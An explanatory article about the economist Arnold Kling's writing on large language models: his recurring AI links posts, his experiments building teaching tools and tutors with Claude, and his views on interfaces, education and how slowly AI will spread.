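# Arnold Kling on large language models: his links posts, his experiments and his assessments

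## Who is Arnold Kling, and what are his LLM links posts?

Arnold Kling is an American economist who writes *In My Tribe*, a newsletter on Substack. He was already blogging in January 2003, mostly on economics and politics, and since late 2022 he has written steadily, as a user, about ChatGPT, Claude and similar systems. He tries them out in his own teaching and writing, and he collects what other people say about them in a recurring feature variously called "GPT/LLM links", "LLM links" and "AI links".

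Kling was a government economist and then a businessman before he became a blogger. Cato Unbound's biographical page, *Arnold Kling*, says he received his doctorate from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1980 and worked on the staff of the Federal Reserve Board, which runs the American central bank, until 1986. He then spent eight years at Freddie Mac, the government-chartered company that buys home loans from lenders. Mercatus Center's *Arnold Kling* also lists both jobs. In 1994 he left to start Homefair.com, one of the first commercial sites on the web, and he sold it to Homestore.com in 1999. On his old home page, Kling advertised his book *Under the Radar*, about starting an internet business without venture capital. He based it on his own experience and that of more than two dozen other entrepreneurs.

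Kling had already seen one new technology, the web, arrive while he was trying to make money with it, and that probably explains a good deal about his AI writing. His post titles often refer to the early web. One likens AI in 2023 to the web in 1993, another is "Waiting for Netscape", after an early web browser, and a third is "From Yahoo to Google to AI". He also regularly complains about programs that make people hunt through menus.

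Kling began blogging with *Great Questions of Economics*, a weblog he wrote to accompany introductory courses. Its successor was *EconLog*, where he wrote alongside the economist Bryan Caplan from January 2003 to August 2012 (Econlib, *Arnold Kling*). After a three-month break, he returned with a site called *askblog*. A post welcoming his return (EconLog, 2012) quotes his rule of keeping his posts "free of put-downs, snark, cheap shots, straw-man arguments" and uncharitable readings of other people.

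Kling was on Substack by the summer of 2021. In *To My Readers*, he tells newcomers that the audience he brought with him had followed him for up to a decade or more, and that almost none of his readers pay. Sidestack's directory entry, *In My Tribe*, gives the newsletter's purpose as "improving social epistemology, rewarding reasoned discourse". Social epistemology is the study of how people form beliefs through one another, including whom they trust and which institutions are good at sorting true claims from false ones. Kling's links posts, in which he quotes another writer and adds a verdict, suit that purpose well. He writes them on many subjects besides AI.

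A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Given the start of a passage, it computes how likely each possible next word or piece of a word is, picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats. Its developers then train it further on examples of good answers and ratings of its replies, so that it can answer questions and follow instructions in ordinary language. A chatbot is a product that lets people converse with an LLM. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, is a chatbot that runs on the company's GPT models. Claude is a chatbot from Anthropic, a rival company. Kling's early titles name products, while his later ones name the kind of program or the whole field.

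### Names and frequency

The feature grew out of a few posts in early 2023. On 24 January Kling included ChatGPT in the title of a set of sociology links, and on 2 February he posted a set devoted to ChatGPT. A few days later Microsoft began testing a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. Journalists soon published conversations in which the chatbot behaved erratically and called itself Sydney, Microsoft's internal code name for it. Kling posted three sets of links in nine days, two of them about Bing and Sydney.

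"LLM" first appeared in the titles on 23 March 2023. Kling varied the title in April, then settled on "GPT/LLM links", which he used for most of the year. He switched to "LLM links" in late December, with one issue of overlap between the two names, and kept it until 28 February 2025. The next issue, on 16 March 2025, was titled "AI links".

Kling's site lists the addresses of his posts, with the date he last changed each one. The list includes 101 links posts up to 23 July 2026 that have ChatGPT, Bing, GPT, LLM or AI in the address.

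| Name in the address | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (to 23 July) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT or Bing, in various forms | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT links | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT/LLM links | 19 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| LLM links | 4 | 30 | 7 | 0 | 41 |
| AI links | 0 | 0 | 13 | 14 | 27 |
| AI together with another subject | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| All | 32 | 31 | 20 | 18 | 101 |

Kling published an issue every eleven or twelve days on average in 2023 and 2024, and at the same pace again in the first seven months of 2026. The busiest month was February 2024, with five issues.

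At least part of the dip in 2025 comes from how Kling sorted his links, not from a loss of interest. Until December 2024 he put most of them in a general post, "Links to Consider", which came out every two or three days, and language models were the only subject with a regular links post of their own. Then he began sorting everything by subject, with separate posts for economics, fertility, psychology and so on. In the summer of 2025 he went back to general posts for a few months, under names like "Some Links", and between June and September only one issue had AI in its title.

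Kling still linked to writing about AI in other posts. On 24 September 2025, a "Some Links" post in his *In My Tribe* included J. Zachary Mazlish on AI, along with Moses Sternstein on health care and the psychologist Steven Pinker on common knowledge. The subject posts returned in October, including "AI links", which had eight issues before the end of the year. The count of 101 is a minimum for how often he linked to writing about AI, because some of what he collected appeared under other headings.

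### How an issue works

The issues are short. The one for 21 June 2026 has four items and about 730 words, of which about 430 are quoted and 300 are Kling's own. Each issue has a subtitle naming the writers or the topics. Each item is an excerpt, usually a paragraph or two, followed by Kling's comment. At the bottom he lists the Substack newsletters he has drawn on.

Kling (2026), in *AI links, 6/21/2026*, opens with a warning from Greg Lukianoff, a lawyer known for campaigning for free speech on American campuses. If AI becomes a tool for enforcing an elite consensus, Lukianoff writes, "it won't need to ban books", because it can make some questions harder to ask, some arguments harder to put together and some conclusions harder to imagine. The thought is that people at least know when a book is banned, whereas a person whose chatbot steers away from an argument may never learn that the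 argument exists.

But Lukianoff says the same technology could also help people challenge assumptions, test claims, expose errors and scrutinize every institution more closely, including AI. He thinks the goal should be an AI that helps us work out when we are wrong, rather than one that tells us what to think.

Kling answers Lukianoff's 91 words with 28 of his own. He sums up Lukianoff's point as the idea that AI could be a tool for clarifying "just how badly the academy is behaving", and adds that "we don't need AI for that."

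The first half of this is much narrower than the idea Kling claims to restate. Lukianoff wanted a tool that would show us our own mistakes, in every institution. Kling limits it to universities and uses it to expose other people's mistakes. In the second half he removes the need for the tool, since he thinks the failings of universities are already plain enough.

He offers no evidence for that in the item. He also does not address the more pessimistic half of the excerpt. He doesn't discuss whether chatbots narrow what people can ask, or what would lead a company to build Lukianoff's second kind of AI when it could build the first. The remark is thin as an argument and hard to reconcile with his 2012 rule about cheap shots, though he made that rule for a different blog. Regular readers, who know what Kling thinks of higher education, will have taken it as an aside.

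Kling comments more on other items in the same issue. The second item is about cognitive offloading, or handing mental work to a tool. Steven Johnson, who writes books on technology and the history of ideas, grants that a student who has Claude write a paper loses by it, but adds that a good search program spared library users the labour of index cards and freed them for harder problems. Kling gives two sentences of summary, then quotes Johnson on showing his drafts to an AI tool and asking what he has missed. Kling then compares using AI to a group project at school, where people who let the others do all the work will get nothing out of it and people who contribute may do well.

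By contrast, Kling writes slightly more than he quotes when he discusses the blogger Scott Alexander's views on how fast AI will spread. He disagrees with Alexander, drawing on his own experience with software, and then quotes a second passage from Alexander that counts against the objection.

The last item goes back the other way, with a story from Phil Le-Brun and Jana Werner about a firm whose security review took far longer than the programming it was checking. Kling's comment is eight words long, and half of them are a phrase of Alexander's from the previous item, so the items in an issue can be connected even though it looks like a list.

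Readers comment on the posts. When Kling wondered in passing why an AI could not take over Alexander's newsletter, or his own, one reader replied that he saw no reason why not, except perhaps that an AI would lack an interesting personality.

The latest issue traceable by name is "Economy and AI links", which Kling's *In My Tribe* ran on 11 October 2026. It featured Kai Williams on robotics data, Gad Levanon on jobs, Ben Moll and Alex Imas on the growth of national output, and Jason Potts on the business model of universities. Most of these people are economists. In June he had quoted a lawyer, a popular author, a blogger and two writers on management, so the people quoted change with the topic, though some names recur. Johnson was in the education links the next day, on "book-friendly AI". Both issues cover universities and what AI does to organisations and work.

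The June issue has no item on AI catastrophe. Kling wrote in *Beyond Language Models* that he doubted "genuine artificial intelligence is close at hand", and he uses the feature mainly to follow what people do with existing systems.

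## What does Kling think language models are good for?

Kling values language models mostly for how they change the way people use computers. He thinks LLMs let people say what they want in ordinary language, without first learning how to use each program. He also thinks that people who bring their own work to a chatbot can get something good out of it. Neither claim requires the models to be intelligent in the way a person is, so he can hold both while doubting that genuine artificial intelligence is close.

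### The web in 1993

In 2023, soon after ChatGPT came out, Kling compared AI with the web of thirty years earlier. The web dated from 1991, but few people used it until 1993, when the Mosaic browser began to show pictures alongside text and let people click from page to page.

Others were making the comparison too. *Back to the 90's* (2023), a January post on a computer science blog, describes how by the early 1990s many homes and most offices had computers, and people dialled into services like CompuServe, Prodigy and AOL. These were "mostly walled gardens", where subscribers saw little beyond what the company supplied. When Mosaic arrived, there were few web pages and they looked awful, but any page could link to any other. The blogger quickly put up a page of their own papers for people to download.

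If AI develops as the web did, individuals should find small uses for it before companies work out what to sell. The profits may also end up in unexpected places. Netscape, whose browser displaced Mosaic, went public in August 1995 to great excitement. Microsoft then gave away its own browser, and by the end of 1998 Netscape had agreed to a takeover by AOL. Kling made his money from a website, Homefair.com, without owning a stake in a browser.

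The part about early uses has held up fairly well. In June 2026, Kling's examples of "power users" were Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about working with AI, and software engineers who use coding agents, which are LLM systems that write, run and correct software from instructions in ordinary language. The web's first users were also enthusiasts and technical people. But the comparison is little help in predicting what comes next, since a page of downloadable papers was no guide to online shopping.

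Who will profit is less clear. John Gruber, who writes about Apple and the software business, argued at the end of 2024 that OpenAI was the Netscape of generative AI (quoted in Willison, 2024). He called the revolution real but expected the technology to become a commodity that many firms can supply and none can build a lasting empire on. Competition between models in late 2026 seems to fit that prediction. At the end of October, Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #192* that Google's newly announced Gemini 4 Carbon had taken first place on the Artificial Analysis index of model quality. Three weeks later, Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was only three points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the same firm's measure, and level with it on another.

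Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, the day of that second post, but this proves little here because Netscape went public too. Gruber would be wrong if the model makers kept large profits for years while rivals matched their products, and it is too early to know whether they will.

The chatbot companies may be more like AOL than Netscape, a possibility raised by the title of *Is OpenAI Today's Netscape or Is It AOL* (2025). Netscape sold a tool for reaching other people's pages, whereas AOL sold a service of its own, as the chatbot companies do. The post also recalls that many websites let Google index their pages and came to depend on the visitors it sent in return, to whom they could sell things or show advertisements. A chatbot that answers the question itself gives people less reason to visit the site, so AI may leave less room than the web did for someone in Kling's position when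 he started Homefair.com.

### Plain English instead of menus

Kling and the usability specialist Nielsen both compare AI to the early web, but they draw opposite lessons about how people should use it. Kling likened AI to the web in 1993. Nielsen (2023), in *Navigating the Web with Text vs. GUI Browsers*, likened it to the web in 1992, when people typed commands and read text, and he thinks typing to ChatGPT is much the same. The web took off only when browsers became graphical, so he wants a similar change for AI. Kling sees typing as an improvement over menus, which he wants to get rid of.

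Kling argued in February 2025 that people should be able to tell computers what they want in plain English, and he returned to the point in June 2026. He writes that menu interfaces, which make users find and click through preset options, "need to die". His newer example was the "courseware" at the University of Austin (UATX), where he taught in early 2026. Teachers use this software to run their courses, and he found its menu interface painful.

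Suppose a teacher wants to extend an essay deadline and tell the class. With typical courseware, the teacher opens the course, finds the essay in the list of assignments, opens its settings, finds the due date, changes it and saves. Then the teacher finds the announcements page, writes a notice, chooses who should get it and sends it. These steps are easy, but the teacher has to learn where everything is, and the next program will have a different layout.

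With the kind of interface Kling wants, the teacher types something like "Give my Tuesday class until Friday for the essay, and tell them", then reads and approves the program's proposed actions. The teacher no longer has to search, but still has to say exactly what should happen and check that the proposed actions match the request.

The change is large by historical standards. *Chatbots and Human Conversation* traces how people have given computers instructions, from punch cards to typed commands to menus and text boxes. At every stage people had to learn the computer's language, and LLMs are beginning to reverse that. Another economist, Brad DeLong, also thinks natural language makes LLMs a very big deal. He adds in *Mondays with the Machine* that this has nothing to do with the models being smart, because he thinks they are not. Kling's argument likewise requires only that a program can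 follow a request, not that it can think.

But Henley (2023) raises a good objection in *Natural language is the lazy user interface*, which is that a chatbot "puts all the burden on the user to articulate good questions". The user has to work out what to ask, when and how to ask it, and what to make of the answer, and then do it all again. In the essay deadline example, a date field makes the teacher pick a day and an hour, but the typed sentence leaves out the hour, so the program has to prompt for it or assume one.

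Willison (2023) quotes the technology analyst Benedict Evans, who saw ChatGPT as both a step beyond graphical interfaces and a step back. Evans wrote that people can ask for anything, including things nobody has built a button for, but they soon have to memorise "obscure incantations", as they did before there were menus, and remember how they did the job last week.

Kling's argument is strongest when people know what they want but can't find it, which is the usual problem with courseware. It is weaker when they don't know what a program can do, because an empty text box doesn't list the possibilities as a menu does. Kling says that power users do things with AI that he cannot, although he too can write to the models in plain English. His experience suggests that asking clearly is not enough and that users also need to know what is possible.

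Somebody also has to replace the menus, because a chatbot can't move a deadline until it has been connected to the courseware and given permission to make changes. Kling suggests that AI might do this work itself, citing the blogger Scott Alexander, who expects AI eventually to install itself in a company's systems and even plan staff training. In Kling's paraphrase, the AI will soon tell managers, "Sit back. I'll kill the menu interface for you." But Alexander was describing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Kling is sceptical about that, so he can't rely heavily on Alexander's prediction. Coding agents might do much of the job without artificial general intelligence.

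### Conversations and group projects

Besides errands such as moving a deadline, Kling uses chatbots to help him study and write. In June 2025 he listed "queries" and "conversations" separately in the title of a post about using AI. In the ordinary sense of the words, a query ends when the answer arrives, as with a search engine, while in a conversation the user can question or build on each reply and write later messages that improve on the first.

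Kling's titles from 2026 suggest what he discusses with Claude. They include "Claude explains John Wallis to me", on the economic historian, "Discussing Iran with Claude" and "Working with Claude on history lectures". In October Kling posted the introduction and epilogue of a book on twentieth-century American history with the note "all my own prose", apparently to tell readers that a language model hadn't written them.

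In June 2026 Kling discussed how much of the work a person should keep, using Steven Johnson's contrast between a student who hands a paper to Claude and a library user who no longer has to use index cards.

Whether offloading work is harmless seems to depend on what the work was for. A teacher assigns a paper so that the student will do the research and writing, and the finished paper is of little other use to anyone. Most people who looked through a library's index cards just wanted to find a book. By the same test, offloading the menus that Kling campaigns against is harmless, because nobody becomes a better teacher by hunting for the due date.

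Johnson's distinction is harder to apply in some cases. A student who asks a chatbot for the five most important books on a subject saves time searching the catalogue, but also skips some of the judging that helps people learn to do research. Applying the distinction requires knowing beforehand which parts of a job teach something, and learners often find that hard to tell.

Johnson calls the opposite of offloading "cognitive uploading", which means using AI to get new ideas to consider. An example is his habit of asking NotebookLM what a draft is missing, which requires the user to have written something first. NotebookLM is a Google product that he helped to develop, and it works from documents the user supplies. In a comment on Johnson's post, one reader described going further and agreeing rules with Claude for a "learning mode", in which Claude sometimes asks the reader what a passage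 means instead of summarising it. The reader found these questions annoying but the constraint fun, and planned to keep testing it.

Kling's own comparison is to a group project, in which people who leave the work to others "will get nothing out of it". The comparison is good because it puts the responsibility on the user, but it leaves out an important difference. Classmates resent a free rider and may complain to the teacher, while a chatbot will do the whole assignment without objecting. "Nothing" is also too strong, because the free rider misses the learning but still shares in the grade, which is why free riding tempts people.

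Another reader of Johnson's post suggested that the AI could write while the human edits, and pointed out that editing well is at least as hard as writing well. Someone working that way could contribute a lot without writing any of the text. Kling's rule therefore has to count judgement as a contribution, since otherwise every editor would fail it.

Researchers have begun to measure what people lose when they hand work over to language models. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues monitored the brains of 54 people while they wrote short essays. Some used ChatGPT, some Google search, and some had no help. The ChatGPT users showed the weakest neural connectivity, a measure of how closely activity in different parts of the brain is linked, according to Transformer's *No, ChatGPT isn’t ‘making us stupid’*. They also had trouble accurately recalling what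 they had written.

In *Is AI Making Us Lazy?*, Cal Newport takes the brain data as evidence that writing with AI reduces the peak strain on the brain. He also quotes a commentator who thinks this is simply what great tools do. The recordings can't show which view is right, since either kind of offloading would lighten the load. The poor recall is more worrying, because a person who can't remember an essay probably hasn't learned much from it. That fits Kling's warning about free riders, though the study was small, with 54 people split into three groups.

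Kosmyna and colleagues also compared people who had a chatbot with people who did not, whereas Kling's claim is about two ways of using one. To test it, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to let the AI write and others to write first and then ask it what they had missed. They would also have to wait a good while before checking what each group had learned, since a course lasts for months and teachers hope students will remember some of it afterward.

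## What happened when Kling built and taught with chatbots?

Kling built teaching tools with AI, tried them on himself, his students and his readers, and posted what he thought. None of the projects had a comparison group, so his posts are better evidence of where the tools failed than of how much anyone learned from them. He started with an essay grader in late 2023, but most of the projects date from June 2025 or later. He did much of the work with Claude.

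### The virtual seminar

In June 2025 Kling built a virtual seminar on social science by "vibe coding", which means describing a program to an AI in ordinary language and letting it write the code. He divided the course into chapters and the chapters into concepts. A chapter on problems with studies, for example, includes p-hacking, which means running many analyses and reporting only the ones that look significant. In *A Glimpse Inside the Vanity Project*, Kling says that he keeps this outline for his own benefit and that Claude does not need it.

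He also had a bigger idea, a "Substack for Professors". Claude would interview a professor about a course and turn the answers into a seminar like Kling's. Professors could have different students and classroom dynamics, so the students in his own seminar were presumably simulated. He thought he would want funding to hire a developer who could work on it with Claude. He had managed one seminar by himself, but apparently did not expect to vibe-code something other professors could use.

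That September he tried Replit's coding agent, but he went back to Claude for his projects in 2026. When he taught at UATX that winter, he pointed real students to the relevant sections of the seminar. Five weeks into the term he reported that they had not taken advantage of *The Social Code*, which seems to be the seminar's final name. He thought his students generally took on too much, and some were running businesses.

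### Two courses at UATX

Kling taught one course on political psychology and one on public choice, the economics of how voters, politicians and officials behave. He was "on the side of trying to make maximal use of" AI in universities.

Kling began with his students' writing. In *Actually-existing UATX*, he describes pasting a student's paper into Claude along with the problems he saw in it. Claude rewrote the paper, and Kling forwarded the conversation so that the student could see both his criticisms and the improved version. After doing this a couple of times, he leaned toward having students give a first draft to an AI with his prompt and do the rewriting themselves.

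The prompt specifies a journalistic style, with short sentences, concrete examples and no word repeated within a paragraph. The AI is to answer with a table, with the faulty phrase on the left and a criticism and suggested revision on the right. If a student writes, "Due to the fact that sugar growers are few in number, they are able to organize," the AI might suggest "Because there are few sugar growers, they can organize" and ask for an example of something they have won from Congress.

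Students can copy that suggestion, so the prompt only partly leaves the rewriting to them. It also covers only style, grammar and syntax, so a paper could pass while getting the economics wrong. In February Kling called the students' papers very good, but he did not mention the prompt, and he had found their writing authentic before he introduced the prompt.

His best result came from a practice exam in public choice. He wrote it with Claude and sent it out shortly before a snow day, when the students took it instead of coming to class. They gave their answers to any AI they liked, along with a grading prompt from Kling, and sent him the answers and the grades. In *How is teaching going?*, Kling says the AI grading was "almost exactly the way I would have graded the exams". The students evidently wrote their own answers, and most of the students did well.

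This is encouraging, but it is one teacher's impression. Kling does not say how many exams he looked at or how large the disagreements were. He also received the AI's grades together with the answers, and seeing a grade first tends to pull a person's judgement toward it. He could have checked more strictly by grading some exams before seeing the AI's marks and by comparing several chatbots' grades for the same exam.

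The stakes were also low. Kling gave credit to anyone who sent in answers with AI grades, so nobody had a reason to try three chatbots and submit the highest grade. Some students would have done that if the grades had counted.

The coding assignment went less well. Kling asked his public choice students to vibe-code a "virtual wax museum" of public choice and left-leaning economists who would answer policy questions. In January the students had sounded more experienced with software than he expected. He most wanted to hear what they had found surprisingly easy and surprisingly difficult, but few of them told him. It is hard to know whether the assignment was at fault, since the students were short of time and Kling describes himself as a "soft" teacher who doesn't cajole or threaten.

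Discussion in the public choice course was a problem too. Kling had wanted a seminar in which students wrote papers and then talked about them, but he knew so much more than the freshmen and sophomores that he tended to take over and lecture. If he taught the course again, he might give students a list of concepts to study and a few short questions to answer in writing, so that they started with a shared base of knowledge. A computer can help students build that base, and Kling soon began using Claude for this.

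### A teaching assistant for economics

Kling hoped for a freshman economics sequence taught mostly by an AI teaching assistant. When he asked Claude whether this was feasible, Claude replied that it was within the reach of current AI but would take several months to a year, and would be far more demanding than existing courses such as Khan Academy's.

Within days, Kling had a small piece of it. In *Maybe a project?*, he links to an exercise on the production possibility frontier, the set of combinations of two goods that an economy can produce when it uses all its resources.

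Suppose a country can grow 100 tons of wheat or 50 tons of cotton, or any mix on the straight line between them. It must give up two tons of wheat for each ton of cotton it grows. If it grows 20 tons of cotton, it gives up 40 tons of wheat and has 60 left. A program that stores the answer 60 can mark a student right or wrong. But if a student types 40, a good teacher will notice that the student calculated the wheat given up instead of the wheat remaining, and will explain the difference.

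Kling's prototype worked from stored answers, and he said it "does not use any AI". Claude had helped make the program, but no model read what students typed. He expected that AI would later supply more examples and make sure that students were becoming fluent. An ordinary program can produce endless wheat and cotton problems by changing the numbers, so a model would be more useful for reading a student's explanation, or for what Kling called "testing in novel situations", such as a nurse dividing a shift between two wards.

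After a couple more hours of work, the program could keep track of each student's skills. In *Further Progress on AI Teaching Assistant*, Kling explains that it will repeat a skill less often as the student gets answers right and more often as the student gets them wrong. Because the program had no server database, a student who changed browsers would have to start over. Claude did the work very quickly, but Kling found that he would need a more expensive subscription to continue.

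One reader asked how Kling knew whether he was teaching well. The reader wanted to judge both professors and AI tutors by how much their students learned, as measured by tests. Kling's skill tracker already recorded right and wrong answers, so it could have supplied part of such a test. He would also have needed to test the students before they started and to find a similar class learning without the program.

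### The political psychology tutor

By April Kling was working on an AI tutor for political psychology, the course in which discussion had gone better. In *AI tutor*, he says he wants a "Kling bot" that tutors as he would. It summarises a reading and then asks Socratic questions meant to help students understand it by working out the answers. If it succeeds, students will come to class ready for a lively discussion without having to read the material directly.

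The tutor is a "skill" for Claude, meaning a package of instructions and reference material that Claude uses when a conversation calls for it. The student uploads the file, switches it on and mentions the reading by the linguist George Lakoff. Lakoff argues that conservatives think of morality in terms of a household with a strict father, where children learn right from wrong through discipline. The tutor could discuss only this reading, because no other reading had a reference file yet.

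A reader tried an earlier version, and Kling posted the conversation. The tutor asks about the strict father model's view of human nature, and the reader answers that the model encourages the self-reliance people need in a hostile world. The tutor praises the answer, lists what it gets right, explains what it lacks and asks a harder question. It does much the same after nearly every answer. When the reader explains in 23 words why helping someone twice might be worse than helping them once, the tutor replies with about 300.

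Kling found the conversation very sophisticated but the tutor too long-winded. He told the new version to be less verbose and to lead students to specific insights instead of endlessly asking them to "go deeper".

Besides the problem of length, the old tutor gave away the answers to its questions. It told the reader that in Lakoff's model failure "signals a lack of discipline", then asked why conservatives often think it wrong to help people who have failed. The reader replied that welfare doesn't address a lack of self-control. That is a fair answer, but the reader could have taken it from the tutor's previous message, so it didn't show whether the reader understood the idea.

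A student who skips the reading and relies on the tutor's summary is also badly placed to object to the tutor's claims. The tutor asked the reader to connect Lakoff with Eric Hoffer, whose book *The True Believer* is about why people join mass movements. The reader didn't know Hoffer's work, so he asked for a summary. The tutor soon claimed that the strict father worldview creates the "psychological template" for Hoffer's true believer. This is debatable, since Hoffer thought that communist, fascist and religious movements all drew on the same sort of frustrated person.

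Some of Kling's readers also had doubts. One said they would resign if they had to go through all that before each session, and found long chats "deadening". Another had made a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT set up for one task, to answer questions as the reader would. Although it had all of the reader's books and articles, its improvised answers kept distorting their meaning, and the reader gave up. A "Kling bot" could fail in the same way, and students who haven't read the material would be unlikely to notice. A third reader, commenting on Kling's changes, liked the balance between targeted insights and disciplined questions.

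By May Kling was working on the kinds of question the tutor should ask. *Working on the AI Tutor* includes advice, apparently from Claude, that the tutor have students apply an idea and then ask them for evidence about their own example. If a student said that political donors are like a chimpanzee's grooming partners, the tutor would ask what evidence would count for and against the analogy. The old tutor had asked only for the internal logic of Lakoff's model, regardless of what conservatives really believed. Asking for evidence makes students consider whether a theory is true, and they can't answer just by repeating the tutor's last message.

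The term for Kling's own students was about half over in early February, so it should have ended in March, before he posted the April version of the tutor. He could not yet know whether the tutor would make classes livelier.

In July Kling asked Claude to turn the material he had gathered for the tutor project into slides for a talk on *The Three Languages of Politics*, his book about how progressives, conservatives and libertarians each talk about politics in their own terms. Claude asked who the audience was, and Kling replied, "Bright and engaged students". The Claude Fable model produced 18 slides on its first attempt, and he was perfectly happy with them. It then wrote an article version, which he posted unchanged. In *Claude does TLP*, Kling calls it "uncanny" how well Claude captured the points he would have made.

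Kling is a good judge of whether Claude understood his book, but a worse judge of what he himself tends to overlook. The article gives examples of the hidden motives each side sees in the others: progressives think colour-blindness is a cover for hierarchy, conservatives think climate policy is a cover for control, and libertarians think everyone else's compassion is a lust for power. One of Kling's readers pointed out that nobody on this list seems to have a complaint against libertarians, an omission that Kling, a libertarian himself, had let through.

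### The history lectures

Kling also worked with Claude on a series of lectures about American history. Between 2 June and 23 July he posted about twenty pieces on the years from 1898 to 1930. By October the series had reached Reagan and Clinton.

The lecture that introduces the years from 1914 to 1929 compares the country at the two dates. It gives, for example, one motor vehicle for every sixty Americans in 1914 and one for every four and a half in 1929. It also follows several households. In one of them Kenji, a Japanese immigrant, farms land that legally belongs to his American-born son. The lecture sets his story beside that of Takao Ozawa, a real man whom the Supreme Court refused citizenship in 1922. Kenji seems to be an invented figure who makes the law's effects easier to picture.

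Kling also used Claude for research. In July he was looking into why unemployment was still so high in 1939 and suspected that too few businesses had started during the Depression. Nobody at the time tracked employment by firm age, so Kling asked Claude Fable to speculate. Claude estimated that unemployment in 1939 would have been about a quarter lower if businesses had formed at the rate of a normal recession, and about a third lower if they had formed as though there were no recession.

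Kling presents this as speculation, but then says that "something held back entrepreneurial activity" in the later part of the Depression. He may be right, but Claude's figures are weak support because Claude had to construct the split between old and new firms itself. The published write-up also puts the number of unemployed in 1929 at 9.5 million, which is the 1939 figure. The next day Kling used Claude's count of American commercial banks, which fell from 28,820 in 1922 to 23,695 in 1929. Those numbers are much safer to take from a chatbot, since anyone can check them against published records.

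### "A Successful AI Application"

Kling used this title on 6 July 2026 for a post about Aaron Cannon's company, which uses AI for customer research. Kling considers surveys crude and annoying. He thinks a business learns most by interviewing its customers, but interviews take a lot of labour. An AI can do the interviewing, so in this case the technology removes the main obstacle to a method that already worked.

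Kling's evidence is an interview that Cannon gave to the investor Joe Lonsdale, and founders have an incentive to praise their own companies. Still, Cannon has had to persuade businesses to buy his product, a test that Kling's free teaching tools have not faced. At first, some potential customers did not know what LLMs were. Cannon thinks the market shifted within the past 12 to 18 months, and that buyers now see customer research as an outstanding use of AI.

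Kling had been through something similar with his website for home buyers. His first sales call, in 1994, was to a large mortgage lender, which drew up a contract describing the Internet as a service owned by Arnold Kling. He later took on a business partner, who noticed that much of what the company gave customers was an education about the web and suggested charging "tuition". Once the partner began charging it, the company became profitable.

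## Where does Kling find the models weak, and how fast does he expect them to spread?

Kling thinks LLMs are weak at problems that involve the physical world or other people, and he expects the models to spread slowly. He finds the coding tools too hard for most users, and he thinks the slow procedures of large organisations will often delay AI even where it works. Better models could fix some of these problems, but an organisation's procedures can stay slow however good the models are.

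### Physical and social problems

In *Beyond Language Models*, Kling divides problems into digital, physical and social ones, and says LLMs have mastered only the digital ones. He considers physical problems more complex, and social problems more complex still because culture changes so fast. People who hope that today's models will cure cancer are therefore asking them to work outside the digital realm. In education he stresses motivation, citing a newsletter about Alpha School, a private school that teaches with AI but also works hard to make students want to learn. This fits his own experience at UATX, where his students had his virtual seminar but didn't use it.

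His most interesting example is cybersecurity, which looks purely digital. Kling wants easy access to his bank account, but whatever makes access easier for him also makes it easier for criminals posing as him. He wastes much more time proving his identity than he did twenty years ago, and he is still vulnerable. He concludes, like the economist Thomas Sowell, that social problems have no solutions, only trade-offs. That may be too pessimistic, because technology can sometimes improve both sides of a trade-off. For example, a fingerprint reader is quicker than a long password and harder for a remote thief to get past.

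In an article for Reason, Kling also argued that AI cannot make central planning work, because it can't solve the "wicked problems" that policy makers face. These are problems where people disagree about what the problem is and what would count as solving it.

Ranking problems by complexity is a flawed way to judge where AI will be useful, because people find the complex ones hard too. AI only has to do better than people do now, or help them do better. One of Kling's readers made this argument about courts, government offices and schools, which the reader thinks work so badly that the public would lose little if AI took over much of what they do. The reader mentioned Canada and Brazil, which have tried AI-assisted settlement of small civil claims, though a human or the parties themselves often make the final decision. Kling has also praised an AI product that interviews customers, which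 is a social task.

Kling still holds this conclusion. On 8 October 2026 he published "Artificial Narrow Intelligence" and wrote in its subtitle that the political writer Yuval Levin shares his scepticism about artificial general intelligence. He answered some of the comments in a second post the same day.

### How the models write

Kling also has a smaller complaint, about style. In *AI links, 3/6/2026*, Kling (2026) quoted the literary scholar Hollis Robbins on chatbots' habit of writing "not X but Y". An LLM represents words as lists of numbers, and words that appear in similar sentences get similar lists. "Hot" and "cold" get similar lists, for example, because soup can be too hot or too cold. Robbins thinks the model does not inherently compute that they are opposites, so it writes out both the rejected term and the right one. A reader who never believed X then spends a few seconds on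 an unneeded correction. Kling added that this insults the reader's intelligence.

Robbins's explanation is doubtful. A chatbot can name the opposite of "hot" at once, so it must have some way to tell the two apart, and politicians used the same construction for emphasis long before chatbots existed. But the habit is annoying whatever causes it. Kling didn't blame a particular model. In July he posted Claude Fable's article about his book unedited, so at least one model's prose had become good enough for him.

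### Tools for experts

In the same March issue Kling quoted the British author Ian Leslie, who reported after a gathering of technologists that vibe-coding apps "are not, in fact, easy to use". Leslie thinks people need technical knowledge, an engineer's intuitions and a lot of practice with LLMs to get the best out of these apps. Kling called this true and important. He said the new coding agents were no longer passed off as vibe-coding apps and were "just tools for advanced software engineers". He was speaking partly from experience, having tried Replit's agent.

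Anthropic has contrary evidence from a study of 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. Users' knowledge of the subject the software was for mattered more than their programming skill, according to the news roundup *Alibaba and ByteDance quash human-like bots*. An accountant who can't program, for example, can still see that a ledger is wrong. Kling's economics exercise is similar, because he knew which skills a student had to practise and Claude could do the programming.

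But everyone in Anthropic's study had already chosen to use a coding agent. People who tried one and gave up, or never thought of trying, would hardly appear in the data. One of Kling's readers, a longtime programmer, keeps inviting his wife and children to have an AI make an app for something they care about. They shrug and go back to what they were doing. The reader suspects his years of frustration with programming gave him a drive they lack.

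The programmer Simon Willison (2026) takes a position between Kling's and Anthropic's. He finds that people who stopped coding years ago can use agents very effectively, especially if they have since become managers. They know how to communicate clearly, set achievable goals and supply the relevant background. By his account, experience matters, as Kling says, but it doesn't have to be recent or especially advanced.

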